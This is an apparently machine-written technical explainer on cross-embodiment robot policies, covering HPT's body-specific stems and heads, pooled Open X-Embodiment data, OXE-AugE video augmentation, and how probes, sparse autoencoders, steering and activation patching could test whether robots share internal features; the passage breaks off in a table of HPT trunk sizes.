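# Cross-embodiment robot policies with body-specific inputs and outputs: which internal features robots share

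## Robot bodies, policies and circuits

A robot policy is a neural network that takes in what a robot senses and the task it has to do, and outputs the robot's next actions. Researchers have conventionally trained a separate policy for every robot. A cross-embodiment policy controls many different robots with one network. Each kind of robot has its own small input and output modules, and the large middle part of the network has weights that all the robots share. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot to make it possible to train one policy for many robots.

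*Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an embodiment, or body, as a robot with its own set of sensors and actuators, together with the observations and commands that go with them. By this definition, two identical arms with different grippers are two separate embodiments.

A robot's policy is one part of a loop, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Physical AI*. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, the policy selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next. The actions therefore have to achieve the intended result, such as putting a cup on a shelf, rather than just look plausible.

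### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands many times a second. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded command. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning.

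Robot policies can learn tasks from small amounts of data. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a two-arm robot called ALOHA for under $20,000. They recorded 50 demonstrations for most of their tasks, or roughly ten minutes of movement per task. In one task, the policy trained on these demonstrations slotted a battery into a remote control with 96% success over 25 attempts.

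A typical weakness of imitation is that errors compound. A small mistake moves the arm to a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next output is likely to be worse. The errors grow until the arm is far from any position the demonstrations cover.

### One arm and two arms

The simpler of the two example robots is a single arm with a gripper. Each command is 7 numbers: the hand's movement along x, y and z, its rotation in roll, pitch and yaw, and the opening of the gripper. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) uses this format for all the single arms in CrossFormer, a policy that also controls wheeled and legged robots. The numbers give a change relative to where the hand is now, and the arm's own controller calculates which joints must turn.

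The other example is ALOHA, which has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. Its commands have 14 numbers, 7 per arm, and each number is a target position for one joint or gripper. The set of commands that a robot accepts is its action space. Both robots' action spaces use seven numbers per arm, but the numbers control different things. For example, the third number raises or lowers the hand of the single arm, while on ALOHA it sets the angle of one joint.

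Even single arms that share a command format may move very differently in response to the same command, as O'Neill and colleagues point out. They converted their training data to the same 7 numbers but did not align the coordinate frames, and they let the values stand for positions or velocities, absolute or relative, as each laboratory had recorded them. Arms also differ in reach, so a movement that one can make may be impossible for another.

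Robots also differ in their proprioception, which is their readings of their own state, such as joint angles and gripper position. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained for ALOHA receives 14 such readings along with images from four cameras. CrossFormer also takes joint positions as input when it controls a two-arm robot, but its listed inputs for single arms include no proprioception, so it has to get the arm's pose from the camera images.

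Many policies predict several consecutive actions at once, called an action chunk. For ALOHA, a chunk of *k* actions is a table of *k* × 14 numbers. Chunking gives errors fewer chances to compound. Zhao and colleagues varied *k* on two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations, and average success rose from 1% at *k* = 1 to 44% at *k* = 100. Success dipped slightly at *k* = 200 and 400, which they attribute partly to the robot no longer reacting to what happens during the chunk.

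CrossFormer predicts 4 actions at a time for a single arm and 100 for two arms. The single arm runs at 5 to 15 actions a second and the two-arm robot at 20, so each prediction covers less than a second of movement on the first and five seconds on the second. This matters when comparing the network's internal state on the two robots, because the state has to support plans of very different lengths.

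### Stem, trunk and head

The large shared network is a transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that represents, for example, a patch of an image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Each layer updates every token, first by mixing in information from other tokens (attention) and then by processing each token separately. The activations are the tokens' values after a given layer. They change with every new camera image, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

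With this in place, the common form of the policies fits on one line:

action = headₖ(trunk(stemₖ(observation)))

Here *k* is an index for the body, the dataset or the type of action. The stem turns the sensor data of *k* into tokens, the trunk is the transformer, and the head turns the trunk's output into commands in the format of *k*. Stems and heads have separate weights for each *k*. The trunk has no index because its weights are the same for every *k*.

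The terms come from HPT, the policy family that Wang and colleagues introduced. Their training objective shows what the sharing amounts to. For K datasets D₁ to D_K, training minimises the sum

Σₖ L(stemₖ, trunk, headₖ; Dₖ)

where L measures the gap between the predicted and the recorded actions. Every dataset pulls on the trunk's weights, while a stem or head changes only when its own data come up in training.

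The meaning of *k* differs between models. HPT has one stem and one head for each dataset. CrossFormer has four heads for 20 embodiments, one for each type of action, so all its single arms share a head. Its embodiments also share some of what the formula assigns to the stem, because cameras of the same type use the same image encoder. For example, the same encoder processes the view of the table whether one arm or two stand beside it.

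Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and usually start from a pretrained vision-language model. Some, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, add an action expert, a separate part that generates movement from the vision-language model's activations.

### Features, and how to find them

The individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate carries parts of many quantities. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent a quantity. For example, if the activations move steadily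 along one direction as the gripper approaches a bowl, that direction is a feature for the distance to the bowl.

The simplest way to look for a feature is with a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a known quantity from the policy's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h, with w and b fitted to recorded episodes. For example, one could record a few hundred grasps in a simulator, which supplies the true distance between gripper and bowl at every step, and fit w and b to predict that distance. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, fit one probe for each number in the action. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it, so they also remove the probe's direction from the activations and check for an effect.

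Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

The directions u are the features, each α is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ), where x̂ is the rewritten activation. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. After training, researchers name each feature by comparing when it is on with what the robot was doing.

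Ahmed and colleagues give an example of how a policy's internal features can help explain a failure. A gripper closes short of a bowl, and nobody can tell from outside whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper about to close" is on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is off, closing too early is the better explanation.

However, an SAE can capture most of the variance in a policy's activations and still fail to preserve its behavior. On π0.5, Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens before reconstructing them with an SAE. Task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstructions captured more than 95% of the variance. The missing variance evidently included information the robot needed to distinguish approaching an object from handling it.

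### From features to causes

Testing whether a policy acts through a feature requires intervening on that feature. One way is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or holding its strength at a high value, while the robot runs. If the feature represents "arm moves down next" and the policy acts through it, steering should make the arm move down.

Steering a feature often moves the robot in the direction the feature is named for. Ahmed and colleagues tested features for fourteen kinds of motion on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. For twelve of them, steering raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. On π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Steering the feature for motion along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while steering random features gave 0.48. Ahmed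 and colleagues attribute the inversion to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a mistaken name. Even so, a feature that correctly predicts a movement can push the arm the opposite way, and only intervening on the feature reveals this.

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another and observing what changes. Grant and colleagues extended it to whole robot episodes and called the method activation injection. They recorded a policy doing task A and then, at every time step of task B, overwrote the activations at chosen layers with the recorded ones. π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though its cameras showed the scene of task B. SmolVLA, a smaller model, did so 52.1% of the time.

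They repeated the test on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm released at the old position, holding the wrong block if one was there and nothing otherwise. The injected activations seem to have encoded a position in the workspace, not the object itself. This could be a problem for a policy that controls many bodies, because a position that suits one arm may be out of reach for another.

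A circuit is a set of features, or of larger components such as attention heads, and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, and is unrelated to the output heads described above. A circuit for grasping might have one component that identifies the bowl named in the instruction, another that passes the bowl's position to the action tokens, and a third that triggers the gripper once it is near the bowl.

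Researchers first searched for circuits in language models. To find them, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) runs a model on an altered input, stores the activations, copies them into the normal run one attention head at a time, and ranks the heads by how much each copy shifts the probability of the answer. In a robot the answer is a movement, so the heads have to be scored by the change in the action or the success of the task. The method is also slow for large networks. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), this is why researchers turned to attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each copy from gradients.

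Patching has already narrowed down where to look in some VLAs. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) found that in three models the action expert draws the information that matters from a narrow band of middle to late layers. Limiting the expert to 3 of 36 layers barely changed task success over 3,000 episodes (46.7% against 46.9%), which is good evidence that the paper identified the right band. The token positions varied by model, with MolmoAct2 representing the task at the text tokens after the instruction and π0.5 representing it at image tokens as well.

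### Shared weights, separate features

All of these methods examine a network while it runs on particular inputs, which for a robot policy means while it controls a particular body. A feature found in the trunk with one body may therefore not appear with the others, even though they all share the trunk's weights.

Two robots could share a trunk's weights without sharing any features. In a trunk with 512 numbers per token, for example, robot A's stem could write only into the first 256 and robot B's only into the rest. If the trunk's weights never mixed the halves, no feature found on A would exist on B. Real trunks are unlikely to split so cleanly, but the sum of losses above doesn't rule it out, because training rewards accurate actions on each dataset and two half-width networks inside one trunk could produce them. The trunk also has a way to treat bodies differently. In CrossFormer, each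 head reads from tokens at fixed positions in the sequence, and Doshi and colleagues note that these positions indicate which type of action the network should produce.

There are also reasons to expect robots to share features. A cup looks much the same to any camera, and a trunk of limited size has limited capacity for a separate cup detector for each arm. But each robot's head converts even a shared feature into motor commands differently, so the same intervention may move two robots differently. Specific tests are therefore needed to determine whether a circuit found on one robot predicts what the policy does on another.

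Whether robots share internal features determines if someone who must vouch for a policy on many robots can inspect it carefully once or must inspect it on each body. If features are not shared, a failure alarm that worked on the inspected arm could miss the fault on another robot, and a correction could fail to fix it or push that robot the wrong way.

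## Open X-Embodiment: training on pooled data from many robots

Training one network for many robots requires recordings from many robots, but a typical robot dataset covers one robot in one place. In Open X-Embodiment, O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 such datasets from 34 laboratories. They counted more than a million trajectories, each a recording of one attempt at a task, across 527 skills and 160,266 tasks. The 22 robots include single arms, two-arm robots and four-legged robots, but most of the skills are forms of picking up and placing objects.

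The collection has grown since 2023, and version 1.1 has 2.4 million trajectories, according to *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025). About 1.4 million of them show real robots handling objects, and most of the rest come from simulations, navigation, walking robots and people.

The Open X-Embodiment collaboration built its dataset by converting existing robot datasets to one file format. The format keeps each robot's own camera images and commands, so anyone training a policy on the data still has to decide how to make the recordings comparable.

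### A common format for images and actions

O'Neill and colleagues trained two policies, RT-1-X and RT-2-X, on data from nine kinds of arm. They kept one camera view from each dataset and resized its images to a common resolution. The policies receive these images and a written instruction, and output the 7-number hand command described above, plus an eighth number that ends the episode.

Arms differ in how far they move per command, so O'Neill and colleagues normalised each dataset's actions to a common range. They then divided the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins, so the policy predicts a movement by choosing a bin for each number. When the policy runs, software converts the chosen bins back into a movement on the scale of the robot in use.

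For example, suppose arm A can move its hand at most 2 cm per step and arm B at most 10 cm, and normalisation maps both ranges to −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 falls at bin (0.5 + 1)/2 × 256 = 192 for both arms, but it moves A by 1 cm and B by 5 cm. A feature that pushes the output towards bin 192 therefore represents half of the arm's largest step, not a fixed distance. If a researcher found this feature on A and named it "move 1 cm", the name would be wrong for B.

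Normalisation changes the scale of the numbers but not which direction each one refers to. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy for arms, wheeled robots and several other machines, using nine of the Open X-Embodiment datasets. Even after they converted all nine to relative hand movements, the first number could mean left, right or forward depending on the dataset. They corrected this manually, comparing sample images from before and after an action to see which way the hand had moved, then swapping axes and signs until the datasets roughly agreed. An exact correction would have required the camera's position relative to the robot, which most of the datasets lack.

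Other groups aligned different parts of the data. For the Octo policy, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) kept only datasets with relative hand commands and encoded an open gripper as 1 and a closed one as 0 in all of them.

RT-1-X and RT-2-X were trained on the unaligned data without a separate stem or head for each robot, so in the formula from the previous section, only the normalisation constants would carry the index *k*. If raising the first number of the action moves the hand left in one dataset and forward in another, the network can output the right number only by identifying the dataset from the image. Training therefore favours a feature that encodes the dataset's identity, even where two robots have nearly identical bodies.

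Full alignment would still not make the robots equivalent. A different gripper can change how the robot touches an object and how it recovers from an error, according to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what robots can reuse from one another.

### Where pooled training helped

RT-1-X is a small network of 35 million parameters that takes the last 15 images as input. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters and started from a vision-language model pretrained mostly on web data. About half of the examples in its further training came from that same web data. It outputs actions as text, using a number to represent each bin of action values.

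O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots. They compared the pooled policies with the method each dataset's creators had developed for it and with RT-1 trained on that dataset alone. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so any difference between them comes from the data.

Pooling clearly helped robots with little data of their own. On five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the creators' method in four cases, and its mean success rate was 50% higher than that of either baseline. On large datasets the small network did worse than its single-dataset counterpart:

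| Test | RT-1, this dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford, tasks from the Bridge dataset | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley, tasks from the Bridge dataset | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot, tasks from the RT-1 dataset | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the shortfall of RT-1-X to underfitting: the network was too small to fit such varied data. RT-2-X eliminated the shortfall, but it clearly outperformed RT-1 in only one of the three tests. RT-2-X is also more than 1,500 times larger than RT-1 and was trained on web data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

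The small size of RT-1-X probably doesn't fully explain its shortfall either. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 27-million-parameter version of Octo on different data and tested each variant 40 times on a WidowX. Average success was 43% with the Bridge data alone, 60% with the RT-X mixture and 83% with Octo's own mixture of 25 datasets. A small network can gain from other robots' data even on an arm that has a large dataset, so the design of RT-1-X, and not only its size, may have held it back.

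O'Neill and colleagues ran a cleaner test of transfer between arms with Google's robot and the 55-billion-parameter models. They chose tasks with objects and skills that were missing from that robot's own data but present in Bridge, a dataset other laboratories had recorded with WidowX arms. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, and RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, in 75.8%. When they left Bridge out of the pool, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. A 5-billion-parameter version trained on the full pool reached 44.4%, so model size mattered here too. In a separate test with unseen objects, backgrounds and environments, pooling made almost no difference (62% without it, 61% with it).

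The result with and without Bridge is good evidence that something the policy learned from WidowX recordings helps it control another arm, but it's less clear what. Leaving out Bridge removes the WidowX arm along with its scenes, objects and instructions. The policy may have learned from Bridge what an object looks like or what a phrase means, and moved the Google robot's arm with features learned from other data.

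### Sampling weights and rare robots

The datasets differ greatly in size, and without a correction the largest would dominate training. Researchers therefore draw each training example from dataset *k* with a chosen probability wₖ. The sum that training minimises becomes

Σₖ wₖ L(stemₖ, trunk, headₖ; Dₖ)

Ghosh and colleagues weighted Octo's training datasets mostly by size. They doubled the weight of the datasets they judged more diverse and lowered the weight of a few repetitive ones. Three datasets each make up 17% of the training mix: one from Google's robot, one from Kuka arms, and Bridge. A door-opening dataset from New York University makes up 0.1%. A batch of 2,048 examples therefore contains about 348 from each of those three datasets and about two from the door-opening one.

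*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses 48 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. It copies the mixture weights for 27 of them from OpenVLA and sets most of the others in proportion to dataset size. *ProMix* (2026) instead learns the mixture weights, with the data grouped by robot or by type of task.

Weighting by dataset does little to balance the data across robots. According to Ji and colleagues, four robots (Franka, xArm, Kuka iiwa and Google's robot) account for over 85% of the real trajectories, while many others appear in only one or two datasets.

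The imbalance could affect which features robots share. A robot that supplies two examples in 2,048 has little influence on the trunk, so the policy probably has to control that robot with features learned for the common ones. A robot that supplies 348 has enough influence for the trunk to learn features specific to it. Finding that a rare robot shares a feature with a common one would therefore be weak evidence that two common robots share features with each other.

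### The robot comes with its laboratory

In the pooled data, a robot usually appears with its own laboratory's room, table, camera positions and tasks. If the trunk's activations differ between two robots, the difference could come from the robots themselves or from any of these confounds, and the data cannot show which of them a feature represents.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how separate 27 of the collection's datasets are. They passed the first image of each episode through pretrained vision models and compared the outputs. The robot datasets formed distinct clusters with very little overlap, and some split into several clusters, whereas ordinary image datasets overlapped heavily. The written instructions did not overlap between robot datasets either, although they were more alike than the images.

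Policies trained on such data may respond to the surroundings and ignore the instruction. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge data. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in the RT-1 data.

The same separation can mislead someone who studies a policy's activations. Suppose the trunk has a feature that is on when the task is to open a drawer and off when it is to stack blocks, whichever robot is doing it. Someone then tries to guess the robot from this feature alone, in 200 recorded episodes:

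| Data | Robot A, drawer | Robot A, blocks | Robot B, drawer | Robot B, blocks | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 200 |
| Crossed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |

In the confounded data, the drawer feature perfectly predicts which robot is in use, although it has nothing to do with the robot's body. A probe trained to tell the robots apart would use this feature, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the probe has found a representation of the body. In the crossed data, where both robots do both tasks, the feature predicts the robot no better than chance. A probe that still succeeds there must be using something other than the task.

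The confound can also hide features that robots share. In the confounded data, the drawer feature activates only with robot A, so it looks specific to A. It might work equally well for B, but the data has no examples of B with a drawer.

More tasks per robot do not solve this unless the robots have some tasks in common. Xing and colleagues measure how strongly two factors u and v depend on each other with the normalised mutual information

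2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here I(u, v) is the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other, and H is a factor's entropy, which measures how varied it is. If two equally weighted datasets have no values in common and the factors are independent within each dataset, this equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the four entropies (each factor within each dataset).

Let u be the task and v the robot. With one task per robot, as in the confounded row above, C is 0 and the measure is 1, which means complete dependence. With ten equally frequent tasks per robot and none in common, C is 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6, and the measure falls to 0.38. But I(u, v) is still one bit, because knowing which of the twenty tasks was performed is enough to identify the robot.

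In simulated tests by Xing and colleagues, more variety within each dataset generally made policies less likely to take shortcuts, but variety that tied two factors together made them more likely to take them. When the researchers raised the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations of viewpoint and task fell to zero.

A small overlap between datasets can greatly improve how a policy generalizes. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm with two cameras, each of which had recorded only one object and instruction. When the pairings were swapped, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task it had learned from that camera. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped choosing tasks by camera view. These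 experiments varied the camera but used the same arm, so they support the general mechanism but don't show how strongly policies tie a task to a robot's body.

Crossing robots with tasks is also not enough, because rooms and cameras vary too. If robot, room, camera and task can each take two values, there are 16 combinations, and two ordinary datasets typically fill two of them. Some combinations are hardly possible, as in CrossFormer's mixture, where wheeled robots navigate and arms handle objects.

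Some developers have moved away from the collection for related reasons. Xing and colleagues note that π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics mostly use more controlled datasets instead, which hold some factors fixed and vary others.

### OXE-AugE: putting other robots into the same scene

Recording every robot in every laboratory would be prohibitively expensive. Ji and colleagues instead edited the existing videos so that other robots appear to perform the same task in the same place. Their method has three steps:

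1. Find the robot in each image, by combining a trained segmentation model with the outline of a simulated robot in the recorded pose.
2. Remove the robot and fill in the background behind it.
3. Replay the recorded hand path with a different robot in a simulator, and paste the rendered robot into the scene.

A small arm may not reach everywhere a large one did, so the software shifts the new robot's base until its hand can follow the path to within 1 cm. If no position works, the software discards the trajectory. Ji and colleagues applied the method to 16 datasets with about 550,000 trajectories and obtained 4.4 million, covering nine robots. The 16 original datasets make up roughly 60% of Octo's training mixture by weight.

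Ji and colleagues first used simulation to study how converted demonstrations affect a policy. For each of five tasks, they took 200 demonstrations by a Franka arm, converted them to four other arms, and trained separate policies on different selections of the data. Policies trained only on the Franka demonstrations did poorly on the other arms. Adding conversions to three of the four arms led to much higher success on the fourth, often close to that of a policy trained on conversions to that arm. The conversions also helped on the Franka itself when the researchers changed the lighting or blocked part of the image.

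Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 and tested them on a real Franka, using three tasks from Bridge and one new task. Fine-tuning on the data for all the augmented robots raised average performance by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0, compared with fine-tuning on the original WidowX videos. When the Franka had a gripper it was not paired with in the data, OpenVLA averaged 75% and π0 averaged 82%.

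Those percentages include partial credit, so they can be higher than ordinary success rates. The scoring gives 0.3 for moving towards the object and attempting a grasp, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.8 for carrying the object towards its destination, and 1 only for finishing the task. Each policy had 40 trials per gripper. The unfamiliar robot also resembled the augmented robots. Its arm was a Franka, which is one of them, and its gripper was a modified Robotiq, a model that several others use. The simulations held out whole arms, so they are better evidence of transfer to a new body.

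OXE-AugE removes much of the confound between a robot and its surroundings. In 14 of the 16 datasets, the same rooms, tables, cameras and tasks appear with all nine robots, so the scene no longer indicates which arm is present. The other two datasets, RT-1 and Language Table, have no WidowX version because most of their trajectories go beyond that arm's reach.

However, each dataset has only one real robot, and the rest are renderings. The Sawyer, Kinova and Kuka arms appear in these datasets only as renderings, so a feature that separates a Sawyer from a Franka could be responding to image quality. The editing also does not accurately model how objects and the new arm hide one another, which might leave further visual clues.

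In the augmented data, every robot follows the original robot's hand path. Ji and colleagues assume that all the robots can do the task with a similar strategy, and they acknowledge that this neglects differences in dynamics and in how robots interact with objects. For example, a heavier arm might need to approach more slowly, or a three-fingered gripper might need to grasp from another side, but the data doesn't include such differences.

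Because the hand path stays the same, the correct hand command also stays the same once the coordinate frames agree. A policy can ignore which arm is in the picture and still predict the right command, and the data in effect train it to do so. Ji and colleagues suspect that the method works because the policy attends to the gripper's position relative to the object instead of the arm's shape or colour. Any shared features found in a policy trained on OXE-AugE may therefore come from the augmentation, and a policy trained on the original recordings might not have them.

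The edited videos could still help researchers examine a policy that never trained on them. A researcher could show the policy the same scene with two different arms and compare its activations. The room, camera, task and hand path would all match, so any difference would have to come from the appearance of the arm and gripper or from the editing. Comparing two rendered arms, rather than a real arm with a rendered one, would remove much of the editing effect.

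## Input stems: how HPT turns different sensors into the same kind of token

Robots differ in how many numbers their sensors produce, but a transformer accepts only tokens of one fixed width. A single arm might report 7 readings of its own state, ALOHA reports 14, and a small driving robot might report accelerations but no joint angles. RT-1-X and RT-2-X avoided the problem by using only camera images and the instruction. HPT (heterogeneous pretrained transformers), by Wang and colleagues, also uses the state readings. Each dataset has its own stem, an input network that turns the readings into 16 tokens and the camera images into another 16. Some later models, such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also have a separate input network for each body.

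### From 7 or 14 readings to 16 tokens

The stem first normalises each reading using the dataset's statistics. A small network then maps the readings from each moment to a vector of width d, the same width as the trunk (128 in HPT-Small, the default version). During pretraining the policy receives readings from four moments at a time, so the single arm's readings form a 4 × 7 array and ALOHA's form a 4 × 14 array. The small network turns each into a 4 × 128 array. The stem also adds a position code to each row to mark its place in time.

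An attention layer then turns the four rows into 16. The stem contains 16 learned tokens, a 16 × 128 array of weights that training adjusts like any others. For each learned token, the layer calculates how much weight to give each of the four rows and takes the weighted average. In *ding.model.template.hpt*, an adaptation of the stem's code for another software library, eight attention heads do this in parallel. Each head computes

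softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

In each head, Q is a 16 × 64 array computed from the learned tokens, and K and V are 4 × 64 arrays computed from the readings. The softmax produces a 16 × 4 array of weights whose rows each sum to 1, and multiplying it by V gives a 16 × 64 array. Concatenating the outputs of the eight heads gives a 16 × 512 array, which a final linear layer reduces to 16 × 128.

Only the size of the stem's first layer depends on the number of readings. If that layer is a single linear map, as in the adapted code, a stem for 14 readings has 896 (7 × 128) more weights than a stem for 7, out of about 266,000. The other layers have the same shape for both robots, but each robot's stem has its own weights.

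None of the 16 tokens stands for a particular joint, because the small network mixes all the readings from one moment into one vector, and the attention layer then mixes the vectors from different moments. To find ALOHA's left elbow angle in the tokens, a researcher would have to search for a direction, just as in the trunk.

The 16 tokens can also be highly redundant. The blog post *HPT*, which goes through the released code, shows an attention layer with no skip connection, so the learned tokens set the weights of the averages but are not themselves added to the result. If the policy receives only one time step, there is only one row to average and its weight is always 1. All 16 tokens are then identical until position codes are added. Wang and colleagues used a single time step in their simulated transfer tests, so deleting one proprioceptive token there should remove almost no information.

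The stem receives no description of what its input numbers measure, so it has to learn from the data whether, for example, the seventh number is a joint angle or a gripper opening. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the robot's URDF, a file that describes its links and joints.

### From camera images to 16 tokens

The vision stem starts with ResNet18, an image encoder already trained on ordinary photographs, and keeps its weights frozen. The encoder divides each 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid and outputs 512 numbers for each cell. A small network maps each cell's numbers to width d, and 16 learned tokens attend to the cells in the same way as for the readings. If a robot has several cameras, each view has its own small network, and the stem joins their outputs before the attention layer.

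The table follows both robots through HPT-Small. It assumes one camera for the single arm, four for ALOHA, and four moments of input.

| Step | Single arm | ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 4 × 7 | 4 × 14 |
| After the small network | 4 × 128 | 4 × 128 |
| After attention | 16 × 128 | 16 × 128 |
| Image features from the encoder | 196 × 512 | 784 × 512 |
| After the small network | 196 × 128 | 784 × 128 |
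| After attention | 16 × 128 | 16 × 128 |
| Tokens entering the trunk | 32 × 128 | 32 × 128 |
| Tokens leaving the trunk | 32 × 128 | 32 × 128 |
| After pooling | 1 × 128 | 1 × 128 |
| Actions from the head | 8 × 7 | 8 × 14 |

ALOHA's images produce four times as many rows as the single arm's, but both end up as 16 tokens. The compression may lose some precision, because each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and the stem reduces hundreds of cells to 16 tokens. On real robots, HPT policies sometimes poured water before reaching the mug or dropped dog food just in front of the bowl. Wang and colleagues name poor spatial precision as a possible cause and suggest fine-tuning the vision encoder.

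### Trunk, pooling and head

The trunk receives the 32 tokens with added codes for position and sensor type. If the policy also takes a written instruction, a language encoder and another attention layer supply 8 more tokens. The trunk outputs as many tokens as it receives, and HPT averages the output tokens into a single vector. The head, typically a three-layer network, turns this vector into the next eight actions.

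The head receives only the average of the output tokens, which doesn't preserve which token carried a given piece of information. Adding a vector v to one of the 32 output tokens moves the average by only v/32, so steering a single token at the last layer would need a vector 32 times as large to have the same effect as steering all of them.

This design makes some comparisons between robots easier because the pooled vector has 128 numbers for every robot and every head predicts eight actions, whereas the length of CrossFormer's predictions depends on the robot. However, the same direction in the pooled vector's space may still represent different quantities on different robots.

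HPT's separate heads also remove one reason for the trunk to represent which dataset an input came from. Wang and colleagues didn't align the datasets' coordinate frames, but unlike in RT-1-X, each dataset has its own head that can convert actions to that dataset's frame. The trunk could represent "move left" with one feature for all robots, and each head could output it with the correct sign for its dataset.

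### Which weights each batch changes

Training minimises the sum of losses introduced earlier, with one term for each of the K datasets. Wang and colleagues use the Huber loss for each term. If e is the difference between a predicted and a recorded action value, both scaled to between −1 and 1, the loss is

- ½e² if |e| ≤ 0.1
- 0.1 × (|e| − 0.05) if |e| > 0.1

For an error of 0.5, this gives 0.045, while the ordinary squared loss, ½e², gives 0.125, so large errors dominate training less. Wang and colleagues chose this loss to balance the few difficult moments in a recording against the long easy stretches.

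A batch from ALOHA's dataset doesn't update the single arm's stem or head, but it does update the trunk, so the arm's policy still changes. Each stem and head must keep working as other datasets change the trunk. When several computers train at once, the trunk accumulates the updates from all their batches. Larger batches drawn from as many datasets as possible worked better, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they even out the varying updates from different datasets.

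According to the HPT paper's more detailed description of sampling, training draws each dataset with probability proportional to the square root of its size. DROID, one of the largest datasets in the training mixture, has 2.8 million samples, and the University of Tokyo's xArm dataset has 4,860. If size means number of samples, DROID is about 576 times as large, but training draws from it only about 24 times as often. The xArm dataset's stem and head still get far fewer updates than DROID's, while every batch updates the trunk.

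HPT gives each dataset its own stem and head, even when two datasets were recorded with the same make of robot arm. For example, its mixture includes "Kuka" and "Stanford Kuka Multimodal", both recorded with Kuka arms. These two datasets could serve as a control. If the trunk's activations differ as much between them as between a Kuka and a Franka dataset, the arm is probably not the main cause of the difference.

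A single stem is small, but the stems and heads for all the datasets are large together. In liruiw's *hpt-xlarge* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the trunk is a 908 MB file and the whole model is a 1.67 GB file. The parts outside the trunk, presumably almost all stems and heads, therefore take up nearly half of the stored weights. In liruiw's *hpt-large*, the whole model is 620 MB, of which the trunk's 50.5 million parameters would take up about 202 MB at 4 bytes each. A large share of what HPT learns could therefore be specific to individual datasets, although only one stem and one head are active at a time.

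### More datasets and larger trunks

Wang and colleagues pretrained HPT in two main settings. The default setting uses 27 datasets of people steering real robots, with 16,000 trajectories in total and at most 1,000 from any one dataset. The larger setting uses 52 datasets with more than 200,000 trajectories. Forty-one of these datasets come from Open X-Embodiment, seven from simulators, three from videos of people and one from small driving robots.

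The human videos show how little a stem needs as input. One of the video datasets, EPIC-Kitchens, has no robot readings or commands. Wang and colleagues treated the human hand as another embodiment, using its detected position in the image as the "proprioception" and its movement to the next frame as the "action".

They trained trunks of five sizes:

| Version | Layers | Width | Trunk parameters |
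|---|---|---|---|
| HPT-Small | 16 | 128 | 3.1 million |
| HPT-Base | 16 | 256 | 12.6 million |
| HPT-Large | 16 | 512 | 50.5 million |
| HPT-XLarge | 32 | 768 | 226.8 million |
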